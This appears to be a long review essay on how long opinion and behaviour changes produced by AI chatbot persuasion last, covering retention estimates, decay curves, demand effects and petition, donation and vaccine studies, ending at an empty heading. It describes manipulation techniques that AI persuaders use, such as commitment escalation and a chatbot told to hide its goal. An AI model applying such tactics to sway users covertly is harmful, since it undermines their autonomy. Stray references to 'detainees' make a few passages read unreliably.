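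Opinions of presidential candidates were harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale before the 2024 election. Participants then talked with an AI system that argued for one of the two. The effect was about 3 points, measured as the difference between participants who heard the case for Harris and those who heard the case for Trump, because the experiment had no neutral conversation. More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered again.

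The usual summary of this study is that about a third of the effect persisted. That figure comes from comparing each person's changes, not from comparing the two groups. If $t_0$ is a person's answer before the conversation, $t_1$ the answer right after it and $t_2$ the answer at follow-up, Lin and colleagues fitted:

$$t_2 - t_0 = a + b\,(t_1 - t_0) + c\,t_0$$

Here $b$ is meant to be the share of the immediate change that lasted. It was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. It fell to 0.25 under the assumption that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original answer.

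The researchers chose this regression because it can detect a small remaining effect with fewer people than a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up. They simulated 400 combinations of assumptions about how people respond. The regression detected persistence in 85% of them, and the direct comparison detected it in 41%.

However, in the simulated data a voter's second answer differs from the first only because of the chatbot, while real answers also vary by accident. Suppose a voter whose settled preference is 60 carelessly answers 55 before the conversation, then 60 right after it and 60 again a month later. The regression would count this as a 5-point change that lasted completely, although the chatbot did nothing. A careless answer right after the conversation would look like a change that disappeared. The figure of 0.34 could therefore be too high or too low, and adjusting for the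 first answer doesn't fully solve the problem.

Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the argument each person heard was chosen at random. In this comparison, 26% of the initial effect remained, but that was less than a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

The answers about voting intentions show how uncertain retention figures are. Right after the conversation, the share of people who would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. The share for Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. At follow-up, the differences were 3.0 and 0.04 points, which would mean that 97% of the effect lasted for Harris and 2% for Trump. The gap in retention is more likely due to chance than to anything the pro-Harris AI did better.

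### Policy opinions after five to ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026 they invited their participants back, and about 69% of those in the policy experiments (2,782 of 4,055) rated the policies again. The median wait was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

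| | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

If we divide the ends of each interval by the immediate effect, retention is between about 3% and 26% for AI and between −15% and 26% for human persuaders. The study therefore can't show that AI's influence fades more slowly than a person's. It does show that AI was still ahead at follow-up by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 points right after the conversations.

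People who had talked with AI and people who had talked with a human returned for the follow-up at similar rates, and AI's advantage remained after corrections for dropout. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister a plan for the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less room to pick a favorable analysis. Participants also had about four conversations each, mostly on different issues, though some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. A later conversation could have reinforced or obscured the effect of an earlier one.

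### Smaller and shorter studies

Several smaller studies report that a change lasted or even grew. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the effect of arguing for leniency lasted two weeks but didn't grow, although the paper describes its effects as becoming stronger. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that argued for a different rating and others with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings had fallen by 0.50 points right afterward and by 0.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed neutrally also fell, by 0.03 and then 0.20 points, and subtracting these leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times.

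Even that is uncertain because the chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high or low answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, which would look like persuasion in both directions. The acts discussed neutrally started near the midpoint on average, so they can't show how large this drift would have been. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

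Mahjabin and Baten's study of intellectual humility, in which retention was 1.02 after 14 days, was larger, starting with 400 people. But the effect was only 0.187 points, and the interval for the difference between the immediate and later effects runs from about −0.09 to 0.09 points, so about half of the effect could have disappeared undetected. The chatbot also had people practice a way of thinking and didn't argue for a position. Participants applied the idea of humility to examples and then invented their own.

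Sheen's *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks after they talked with GPT-3.5 about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument. After seven weeks, only arguments in the form of a story still had a detectable effect, but across all four kinds some change remained at 18 weeks. Sheen found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the kinds of argument, so the results don't show that the effects of stories last longest.

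People can also keep their opinion but hold it less firmly. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken participants' political views, and compared both with a non-political conversation. Participants became less confident in their views, and the drop lasted up to 21 days. The researchers found no evidence that AI could make people more confident.

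Other effects mostly fade within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with either a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy or another bot about cats and dogs. The first conversation made them feel warmer toward Republicans, but when 84% of them answered again a week later, most of the effect was gone, leaving about 0.15 standard deviations.

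| Topic | Persuader | People at start | Compared with | Follow-up | Returned | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | GPT-4 Turbo | 774 | Neutral chat | 2 months | 68% | No detectable loss |
| British political issues | GPT-4o | UK adults | No persuasive chat | 1 month | — | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump | AI system with web search | 2,306 | AI arguing for the rival | Over 1 month | 84% | 34% by regression, 26% by group |
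| British policies | Six AI models | 4,055 in all groups | Neutral chat | 5–10 months | 69% in all groups | 14% |
| British policies | Humans | Same experiments | Neutral chat | 5–10 months | Same experiments | 5% |
| Moral judgments | Chatbot | 53 | Neutral chat, same people | 14–16 days | 89% | About 100% for leniency |
| Intellectual humility | Chatbot | 400 | Unrelated chat | 14 days | About 87% | 102% |
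| Warmth toward Republicans | Chatbot | 1,104 | Chat about cats and dogs | 1 week | 84% | Most of it lost |

### Why the results differ

The largest gap in the table is between conspiracy theories and political issues. The AI model and the length of the conversation are unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are closely related and the conversations averaged 8.4 minutes in one study and 9 in the other.

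A more plausible explanation is that a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, while support for a policy is a preference. Someone who learns that a supposed piece of evidence is false may have no reason to trust it again. But good arguments for a policy don't remove a person's old reasons for opposing it, and those reasons may seem more important again once the person remembers the new arguments less clearly.

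ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a trial by Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues with 1,224 people who believed such a theory. (ADL is an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism.) Arguing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their belief, and ADL calls the change durable. Belief fell more than it did after an unrelated chat or a bare notice that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so counterevidence seems to matter more than disapproval.

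Facts also matter when AI tries to persuade people about politics. Lin and colleagues ran further experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, in which they told some of the AI systems not to use facts or evidence. In Poland, this cut the effect of the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki from 5.2 points to 0.4. But these results concern the immediate effect, which could still fade even if it depends on facts.

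Personal relevance might also help a change last, but it is apparently not enough on its own. The people in the conspiracy study chose the theory themselves and explained why they believed it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people one of ten policies. The American voters also picked the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why, yet most of the effect on them disappeared.

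Rival messages may also explain why some of the effect faded, since voters in a presidential campaign hear from the other side every day. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking participants how closely they had followed news about the candidates in the past month. They found no clear sign that attention to the news changed how much of the effect on candidate preference lasted. The test was weak, though, because the question didn't distinguish news that supported the chatbot's arguments from news that contradicted them. If supporting news preserved the effect in some people and opposing news erased it in others, the two could have canceled out.

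The same survey asked people what they remembered of the conversation. Those who remembered something seemed to keep more of their change in candidate preference, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sheen found that people who remembered the chat vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This fits the older finding that arguments can influence opinions after people have forgotten them. People may also remember a conversation vividly because it changed their mind.

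Researchers have also proposed that careful thought explains the difference. Costello and colleagues suggest that their participants seriously considered the evidence, which would help the change last, but they didn't test this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to think of objections. If so, AI's effect should have faded faster than human persuaders' effect. It didn't appear to, but the intervals were as wide as 3% to 26% and −15% to 26%, so a considerable difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

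Dropout is a poor explanation for the difference between the studies' results. Almost the same share of people returned in the conspiracy study (68%) as in the ten-month study (69%), yet practically none of the effect was lost in the first, while most of it was lost in the second. Dropout can still distort each result. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee worried that people willing to keep talking with a chatbot may also be easier to persuade, and asked how many had left after a month. The dropout rate was 16%, with no significant difference between the two candidates' groups.

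The main explanation, that factual beliefs stay changed longer than preferences, is therefore still untested. Researchers could test it by having the same model argue with similar people about either a factual claim or a policy, then surveying both groups on the same dates.

### The shape of the decay

An effect with a constant half-life loses the same fraction every month. If 40% is left after one month, retention after $t$ months would be:

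$$\text{Retention}(t) = 0.4^{t}$$

If 40% of the effect carried over from each month to the next, $0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$, or 0.01%, would remain after ten months. An immediate effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points.

Sampling error can't account for the difference. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is about 300 times what the formula predicts. The shorter wait in the third experiment doesn't explain it either, because the formula gives 1%, or 0.13 points, after five months.

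However, the 40% and the 14% come from different studies, and nobody surveyed the participants in the longer one after a month. If they lost the same fraction of the effect every month, they must have kept 82% after the first month to have 14% left after ten, or 70% to have 3% left, the bottom of the range. So steady exponential decay is possible only if they kept far more after the first month than the 36–42% in the earlier study. That seems unlikely, since both studies had British adults discuss political issues with an AI in conversations of similar length.

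A fast early loss followed by a much slower one is more plausible, and is also what researchers found for newspaper op-eds and campaign advertising. But two measurements can't determine the shape of the curve. In one version, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest disappears with a half-life of between two and three weeks:

$$\text{Retention}(t) = 0.14 + 0.86 \times 0.3^{t}$$

In another, the decay keeps slowing down but never stops:

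$$\text{Retention}(t) = 0.4 \times t^{-0.46}$$

This version only makes sense from about the first month onward, because it gives an infinite effect at time zero. Both versions match the two measurements because their constants were chosen to do so, but they predict different results at other times.

| Months after the conversation | Same fraction lost every month | 14% permanent | Ever slower decay |
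| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | Practically 0% | 14% | 9% |

A survey after three months would be a good way to distinguish the last two curves. For an immediate effect of 12.9 points, they differ by about one point at three months. The ten-month survey had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the new one would need a larger sample. None of these curves fits the conspiracy study, in which the effect did not shrink quickly at first.

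Average retention also doesn't show how the remaining change is spread among people. A figure of 14% could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the others kept nothing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it right after talking with AI. If everyone kept a seventh of their change, most of these converts would have returned to opposing the policy by the follow-up, but if one in seven kept all of it, those people would still support the policy and might vote accordingly.

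## Are AI studies recording changed beliefs or polite answers?

The retention figures for AI persuasion come from what people say in surveys. A participant who agrees more with a policy after talking with a chatbot may have changed her mind, or she may be giving the answer she thinks the researchers want. Politeness probably explains little of the large immediate effects, but it is harder to rule out as an explanation for the point or two that remains months later.

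### How an answer can move without the belief

A *demand effect* occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. Participants in persuasion studies can easily guess this if they rate a policy, hear a chatbot argue for it and then see the same question again. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an experiment during the 2024 US elections, 73% of respondents thought one aim of the study was to understand how online creators affect political attitudes.

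*Social desirability* is the wish to look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find. People may be embarrassed to admit that they still believe a conspiracy theory after a chatbot has rebutted it.

Participants' wish to seem consistent can distort results in two directions. A participant who has just answered 30 may be reluctant to say 45 when asked again 15 minutes later, which makes the immediate effect look too small. If she does say 45 and remembers it six months later, she may repeat it even though she is no longer convinced, which makes the effect look more lasting than it is.

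People may also concede less than their answers suggest. In the original conspiracy study, the statement participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating could mean they had given up one detail and kept the theory. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Just the Facts* (2026) by leaving the evidence out of the statement. Belief fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual wording, so participants were doubting the theory itself and not just the details.

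Participants receive the same pay whatever they answer, so they have nothing like a detainee's motive to fake compliance. But they also lose nothing by giving a polite answer, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, need researchers to approve their work.

### Telling participants the expected result

If participants want to help the researchers, telling them the hypothesis should make the effect larger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five well-known designs with more than 12,000 people. In one, people chose between news stories, and some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make participants more likely to confirm it in any of the experiments.

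The researchers then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for confirming the hypothesis. The bonus increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5 among MTurk workers, but made no detectable difference among people from the survey company Qualtrics. Some participants can evidently produce the expected result and will do so when paid, so the honesty of survey participants who are under no pressure is not evidence that detainees answer honestly.

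Many participants could not pick the hypothesis from a list even after reading it. Inattention can't fully explain the absence of demand effects, although Sood argues that it does in the blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019). In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but had no detectable effect on their behavior, judgments or attitudes. Still, inattention is less likely to prevent demand effects in a chatbot study, where participants have spent several minutes writing replies.

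Mummolo and Peterson also estimated that, in the worst case, people who are good at guessing hypotheses inflate a typical effect by two to three percentage points, from about 18 to 21. An error of that size would matter little for the immediate effect of 12.9 points in the 2026 UK study, but it could account for all of the 1.9 points left after five to ten months.

Researchers can also put limits on the demand effect by pushing people in opposite directions. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), some participants read that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and others that they expected less. If the hints people pick up by themselves are weaker than these, their natural answer lies between the answers of the two groups. For the effect of a treatment, the limits are:

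$$\text{Highest} = T_{\text{up}} - C_{\text{down}} \qquad \text{Lowest} = T_{\text{down}} - C_{\text{up}}$$

Here $T$ and $C$ are the mean answers of the treatment and control groups, and "up" and "down" are the directions of the hint. Suppose people who talked with a persuasive chatbot average 46 with an upward hint and 43 with a downward one, while the control group averages 34 and 32. The effect is then between 9 and 14 points. The method needs more participants because it splits each group in two.

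De Quidt and colleagues tested about 19,000 participants on 11 tasks and found that the limits were 0.13 standard deviations apart on average. The gap grew to 0.6 standard deviations when they told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less. Ratings after the conversation in *Just the Facts* had a standard deviation of 24.6 points, so these gaps would correspond to about 3 and 15 points. The conversion is rough because the tasks were mostly economic games, not opinion questions, but 15 points is as large as the effect of a good chatbot.

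Researchers in chatbot studies don't ask participants for favors, so the smaller figure is the better guide. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes a harsher test, in which researchers gave strong, opposite hints to the two groups they were comparing. The hints never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but in large online samples they could create an effect where none existed. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to handle the problem. That is probably true for large immediate effects, but effects of one or two points need closer checking.

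### When participants know what the chatbot wants

Warning people about a chatbot's aim is a more direct test of whether their answers are merely polite. If they are, the warning should not reduce the change in their answers, and might increase it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Agreement rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

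In *Just the Facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds and by 10.9 points when they didn't. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a similar result for shopping. A "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a promoted product by 5.7 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

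None of these warnings made the chatbot more persuasive, which is some evidence that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought were expected. But a warning can make people defiant, which could hide a demand effect. Participants also learned the chatbot's goal, which may differ from what they thought the researchers wanted.

In another, more informative condition in *Just the Facts*, the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of the usual 10.9. The AI still told people that their theory was false, so its aim was just as obvious, and polite people would presumably have lowered their ratings by about as much as usual. If so, politeness explains at most about a third of the usual drop. But it may explain more, because good evidence may give polite people a respectable excuse to back down.

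### List experiments, payments and implicit tests

Some methods try to get more honest answers instead of measuring the dishonesty. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes the *list experiment*, which researchers use to measure sensitive attitudes. One random group sees a list of, for example, four harmless statements and reports how many it agrees with, but not which ones. Another group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement.

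To measure persuasion, researchers have to do this for both the people who talked with the persuasive chatbot and a control group. In this invented example, the extra statement supports a policy.

| | Average count, four statements | Average count, five statements | Estimated support | Support when asked directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive chat | 2.10 | 2.62 | 52% | 60% |
| Neutral chat | 2.10 | 2.55 | 45% | 45% |
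| Effect | | | 7 points | 15 points |

If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the four groups has 500 people, the 7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 17.5 points. That is too wide to confirm that more than half of the 15-point effect was politeness, as the estimate suggests. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 24,600 people in total, compared with about 1,500 for the direct question. A list experiment also can't show which individuals changed their minds. Because it only hides a person's answer, someone who sincerely wants the study to succeed can still add one to her count.

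Paying respondents for correct answers gives them a reason to say what they believe. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study by Bullock and colleagues in which small bonuses halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, so party loyalty apparently accounted for much of the gap. Bonuses work only for questions with a correct answer, which excludes most policy opinions. They also work badly for conspiracy theories, because a believer who wants the bonus will give the answer he expects the researchers to count as correct.

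To measure preferences, researchers can offer people a real choice instead. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used a $1 payout to measure how much people valued the products they had picked. People the AI had persuaded valued their products at least as much as people who had chosen freely, which is hard to explain as politeness toward the AI.

*Implicit tests* do not ask for an opinion. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, words about immigrants share a key with pleasant words, and in another they share a key with unpleasant words. If she is faster in the first round, her associations with immigrants are scored as favorable. This score is harder to fake than a rating on a slider, though people can do it by deliberately slowing down.

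The main drawback of these scores is that they predict behavior poorly. Reviews have found average correlations with behavior of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, well below the 0.52 for openly stated attitudes. In 2019 Forscher and colleagues pooled nearly 500 studies and found no good evidence that changing people's implicit scores changed their behavior. The scores also measure associations rather than beliefs. A person can learn that a policy would lower rents without reacting any faster to its name.

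### Surveys that seem unrelated

Participants can't try to please the researchers behind a persuasion attempt if they don't know they are answering them. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon describe a way to do this in field experiments. Researchers first invite registered voters to join what looks like an ordinary opinion panel, and mix the questions that matter in with many others. They then randomly assign panel members to talk with a canvasser about either the issue or something unrelated. Later surveys come from the panel, so people have little reason to connect them with the visit. Broockman and Kalla's Miami experiment used this design.

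Most of the cost comes from recruitment, since many people ignore the invitation and many of those who join don't open the door. Hiding the link between the conversation and the follow-up is also harder with chatbots, because participants usually talk to the chatbot inside a survey. Researchers could run the two as separate studies under different names, but they would need a way to match each person's answers across them. Hiding the link completely would still not remove social desirability bias.

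A simpler precaution is to ask the important question only once. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment in which Druckman and Leeper saved it for the final survey, so that participants would not feel they had to keep their opinions stable. But without earlier answers, researchers can't calculate retention for those participants and need more people to get an equally precise result.

Researchers disagree about how much to worry about asking people the same question before and after a treatment. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that such worries could largely be dismissed. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* challenges that conclusion because it came from just six experiments, all with fairly experienced survey takers.

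### Could politeness last for months?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting five to ten months are hard to reconcile with people "saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear". This is a good argument that momentary politeness doesn't explain the effects, because someone who agreed with a friendly chatbot to avoid an awkward moment has no reason to keep agreeing months later.

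The ten-month follow-up is a weaker argument against the possibility that participants wanted to seem consistent. The researchers invited the same people back and asked the same three questions about each policy they had discussed. Few participants would remember an exact number after ten months, but some may have remembered the study and which side they ended up on. A control group doesn't solve this, because its members had not raised their answers and so had no higher answer to stay consistent with.

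The comparison with human persuaders is weak evidence that the answers reflect changed beliefs rather than politeness. Everyone answered the same follow-up survey, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. If people only wanted to please the researchers, the effect should have lasted equally well in both groups, but AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. However, the people who talked with AI had moved further initially, so a desire to stay consistent with their earlier answers could also explain that lead.

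Researchers could test whether participants are repeating remembered answers by randomly choosing some to skip the questions right after the conversation. If the effect months later were just as large in that group, remembered answers could not be the cause.

Politeness could also make retention look too low, because some of the measured decline may come from beliefs that never changed. Suppose that 4 of the initial 12.9 points were politeness that had worn off by the follow-up, and that the 1.9 points left by then were sincere. The real immediate effect would be 8.9 points, and retention would be 21% instead of 14%.

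### Answers that change by accident

People's answers also vary randomly, which is one reason the retention figure for American voters is uncertain. In a large group this variation mostly cancels out, unless the researchers chose participants based on their answers.

Suppose they invite only people who gave high ratings. Some are always that convinced, but others happened to answer higher than usual and will probably give a lower answer next time. This is *regression to the mean*. Its size depends on the *reliability* of the question, which here is the correlation between two answers from the same people when nothing has changed their views. If the population's mean is 50, the chosen group's mean is 85 and the reliability is 0.8, the expected mean when the group answers again is:

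$$50 + 0.8 \times (85 - 50) = 78$$

The group has moved 7 points toward the middle without any persuasion. Now suppose researchers randomly split the group in half, and a chatbot lowers belief by 8 points in one half, but the effect is gone two months later.

| | Before | Immediately after | Two months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment mean | 85 | 70 | 78 |
| Control mean | 85 | 78 | 78 |
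| Difference between groups | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Treatment group's fall since the start | 0 | 15 | 7 |

A before-and-after comparison would show an immediate effect of 15 points and a lasting effect of 7 points (47%), even though none of the effect lasted. Comparing with a control group reveals the error because random assignment gave both groups the same mixture of convinced people and people who had answered unusually high, so both groups' scores drift by the same amount on average.

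Researchers need to survey the control group at every measurement. Minutes after the first rating, many people still remember it and repeat it, so their ratings may not drift much. The drift can be larger two months later, when people have to think again, and researchers would not see it if they had surveyed the control group only on the first day.

In *Just the Facts*, participants' ratings of their belief in their conspiracy theories started near 81. Ratings fell by 14.6 points among those who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points among those who had an unrelated chat. Of the people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% after the unrelated one. Regression to the mean therefore explains very little of the immediate effect. One likely reason is that the researchers selected people mainly for naming a conspiracy theory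 they found convincing, and excluded only those who then rated it below 50.

Readers can easily mistake a comparison between groups for a before-and-after one. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, made this mistake with two large AI studies and later published a correction. But some studies do rely on change over time. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The researchers did not include a group that had a neutral conversation, because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed. Choosing unsure people also reduces the risk that extreme answers will drift back toward the middle on their own. Participants were randomly assigned to a side, so the comparison between the two directions is sound, but the size of each effect by itself still depends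 on the assumption that their beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same.

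## Does a belief changed by AI alter what people do?

Participants can raise a survey rating just to be polite, but giving away money or signing a petition takes more commitment. AI can get people to do both within minutes of a conversation. Researchers have found much less evidence that it changes what people do months later, and some people who act when AI urges them to seem not to have changed their minds at all.

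### Donations to Save the Children

In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could raise money as well as professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or the AI for a median of ten minutes, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. All participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

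| | Participants | Giving above control | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3 pp | 16.6 to 26.0 |
| Canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 pp | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Control | 341 | | |

Each percentage point equals a penny per person. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with AI than with canvassers, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either AI or the canvassers. The AI group gave 1.4p more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. The original gap of 14.7p had therefore probably shrunk by about two thirds or more.

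That interval compares AI with canvassers, and the comparison with the small control group is less precise. Its margin of error was 4.7p in the original experiment. If it grew in the same proportion as the margin for AI against canvassers, it was about 5.0p at the follow-up. The smallest lasting effect that the follow-up had an 80% chance of detecting would then be:

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \frac{5.0}{1.96} \approx 7.1\text{p}$$

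This is a third of AI's original effect, and the follow-up could easily have missed anything smaller. If the effect on giving had lasted as well as the effect on policy opinions did in the same project, 14% of it would have remained, or 3p. The follow-up had only about a 22% chance of detecting that. Even if the canvassers' effect had lasted in full, the follow-up would have missed it about one time in three. The result is good evidence against a large lasting effect, but it doesn't show that effects on giving fade faster than effects on policy opinions.

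It is also unclear how much belief contributed to the first donation. The AI may have convinced people that small gifts do some good, or it may have made them reluctant to refuse. Participants rated their partners on seven persuasion techniques, and AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. Its largest leads were on helping people plan how they would act (15.0 points) and guiding them through small commitments toward a larger one (12.6). Its lead was smaller (10.3) on explaining what donations achieve, which the researchers had told it to do. They caution that participants who felt convinced may simply have rated their partner highly on every technique.

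### Signing without a change of mind

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both opinions and actions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to get some participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked with an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

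The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also increased donations to the organization by 4.9% of the bonus. The effect was weaker on a more tedious task, in which people could click up to 100 times to earn the organization 3p per click. People who had talked with the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was not significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

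The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These correlations compare versions of the AI, so they don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to whether she signs. With so few versions to compare, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

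The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points over control. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose freely among all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7. Some strategies with no detectable effect on opinions still raised signing more than giving facts did.

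The AI was probably getting people to act on beliefs they already held, which political scientists call *mobilization* to distinguish it from persuasion. Its effect on signing was concentrated among people who had supported the petition before the conversation, and its effect on opinions among people who hadn't. A further check suggested that supporters' opinions didn't move less just because they had no room left to move up the scale. A campaign may care only about the number of signatures, but an evaluator who counted each extra signature as a changed mind would be badly wrong.

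Changes in opinion also didn't always come with changes in behavior in a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared talking with Gemini 3 Pro to reading one-sided information cards. On public policy, Gemini changed more opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on whether they donated. On investments, it changed people's preferences and got more of them to stake bonus money on their choice. On health supplements, it changed some preferences without making people more likely to pay for a trial or consult an adviser. The researchers measured all this in a single session, so the study doesn't show which changes lasted.

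### The whale and the shampoo

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, followed people for about two months. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to speak with one of four animated AI characters, type to a text chatbot or have no conversation. One character was a beluga whale that described how climate change was affecting its home. The others were an unnamed woman and likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two equally priced products, one with less packaging, in each of four categories, such as shampoo and snacks.

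People who talked with the characters made 0.40 to 0.61 more low-packaging choices out of 4 than people who had no conversation, though nobody had to buy what they chose. The text chatbot had almost no effect on these choices. None of the conversations detectably increased the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause, or their willingness to share climate information.

Two months later, 287 people chose again. Those assigned to the whale made 0.66 more low-packaging choices than the control group (0.22 to 1.10). The other characters no longer had a detectable effect, and no group's environmental attitudes differed detectably from the control group's.

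The whale's effect can't be credited to a single conversation, because participants could repeat their assigned conversation at a session in between. The whale also did not do significantly better than the other characters, so its success may be partly luck. The control group's average rose from 1.98 to 2.71 without any conversation, perhaps because people learned from the surveys which shampoo the researchers would approve of.

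### Paying for a vaccine

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China, where parents faced a much more expensive decision. The HPV vaccine protects against cervical cancer, but most Chinese families have to pay for it themselves, at about $48 to $183 a dose. The researchers randomly chose half of 180 school classes and gave parents of girls in those classes a chatbot that answered questions about the vaccine. Two weeks later, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 in the control group. Most of these were self-reported bookings. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group.

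The chatbot had no significant effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. It improved their knowledge by 0.70 points on a 10-point test, so some factual beliefs changed even though attitudes apparently didn't. More than 70% of parents were willing to vaccinate from the start, and the chatbot may have helped some of them act by answering practical questions about cost and appointments. The researchers also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, and these reminders alone could have prompted some bookings.

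### When an action is good evidence of belief

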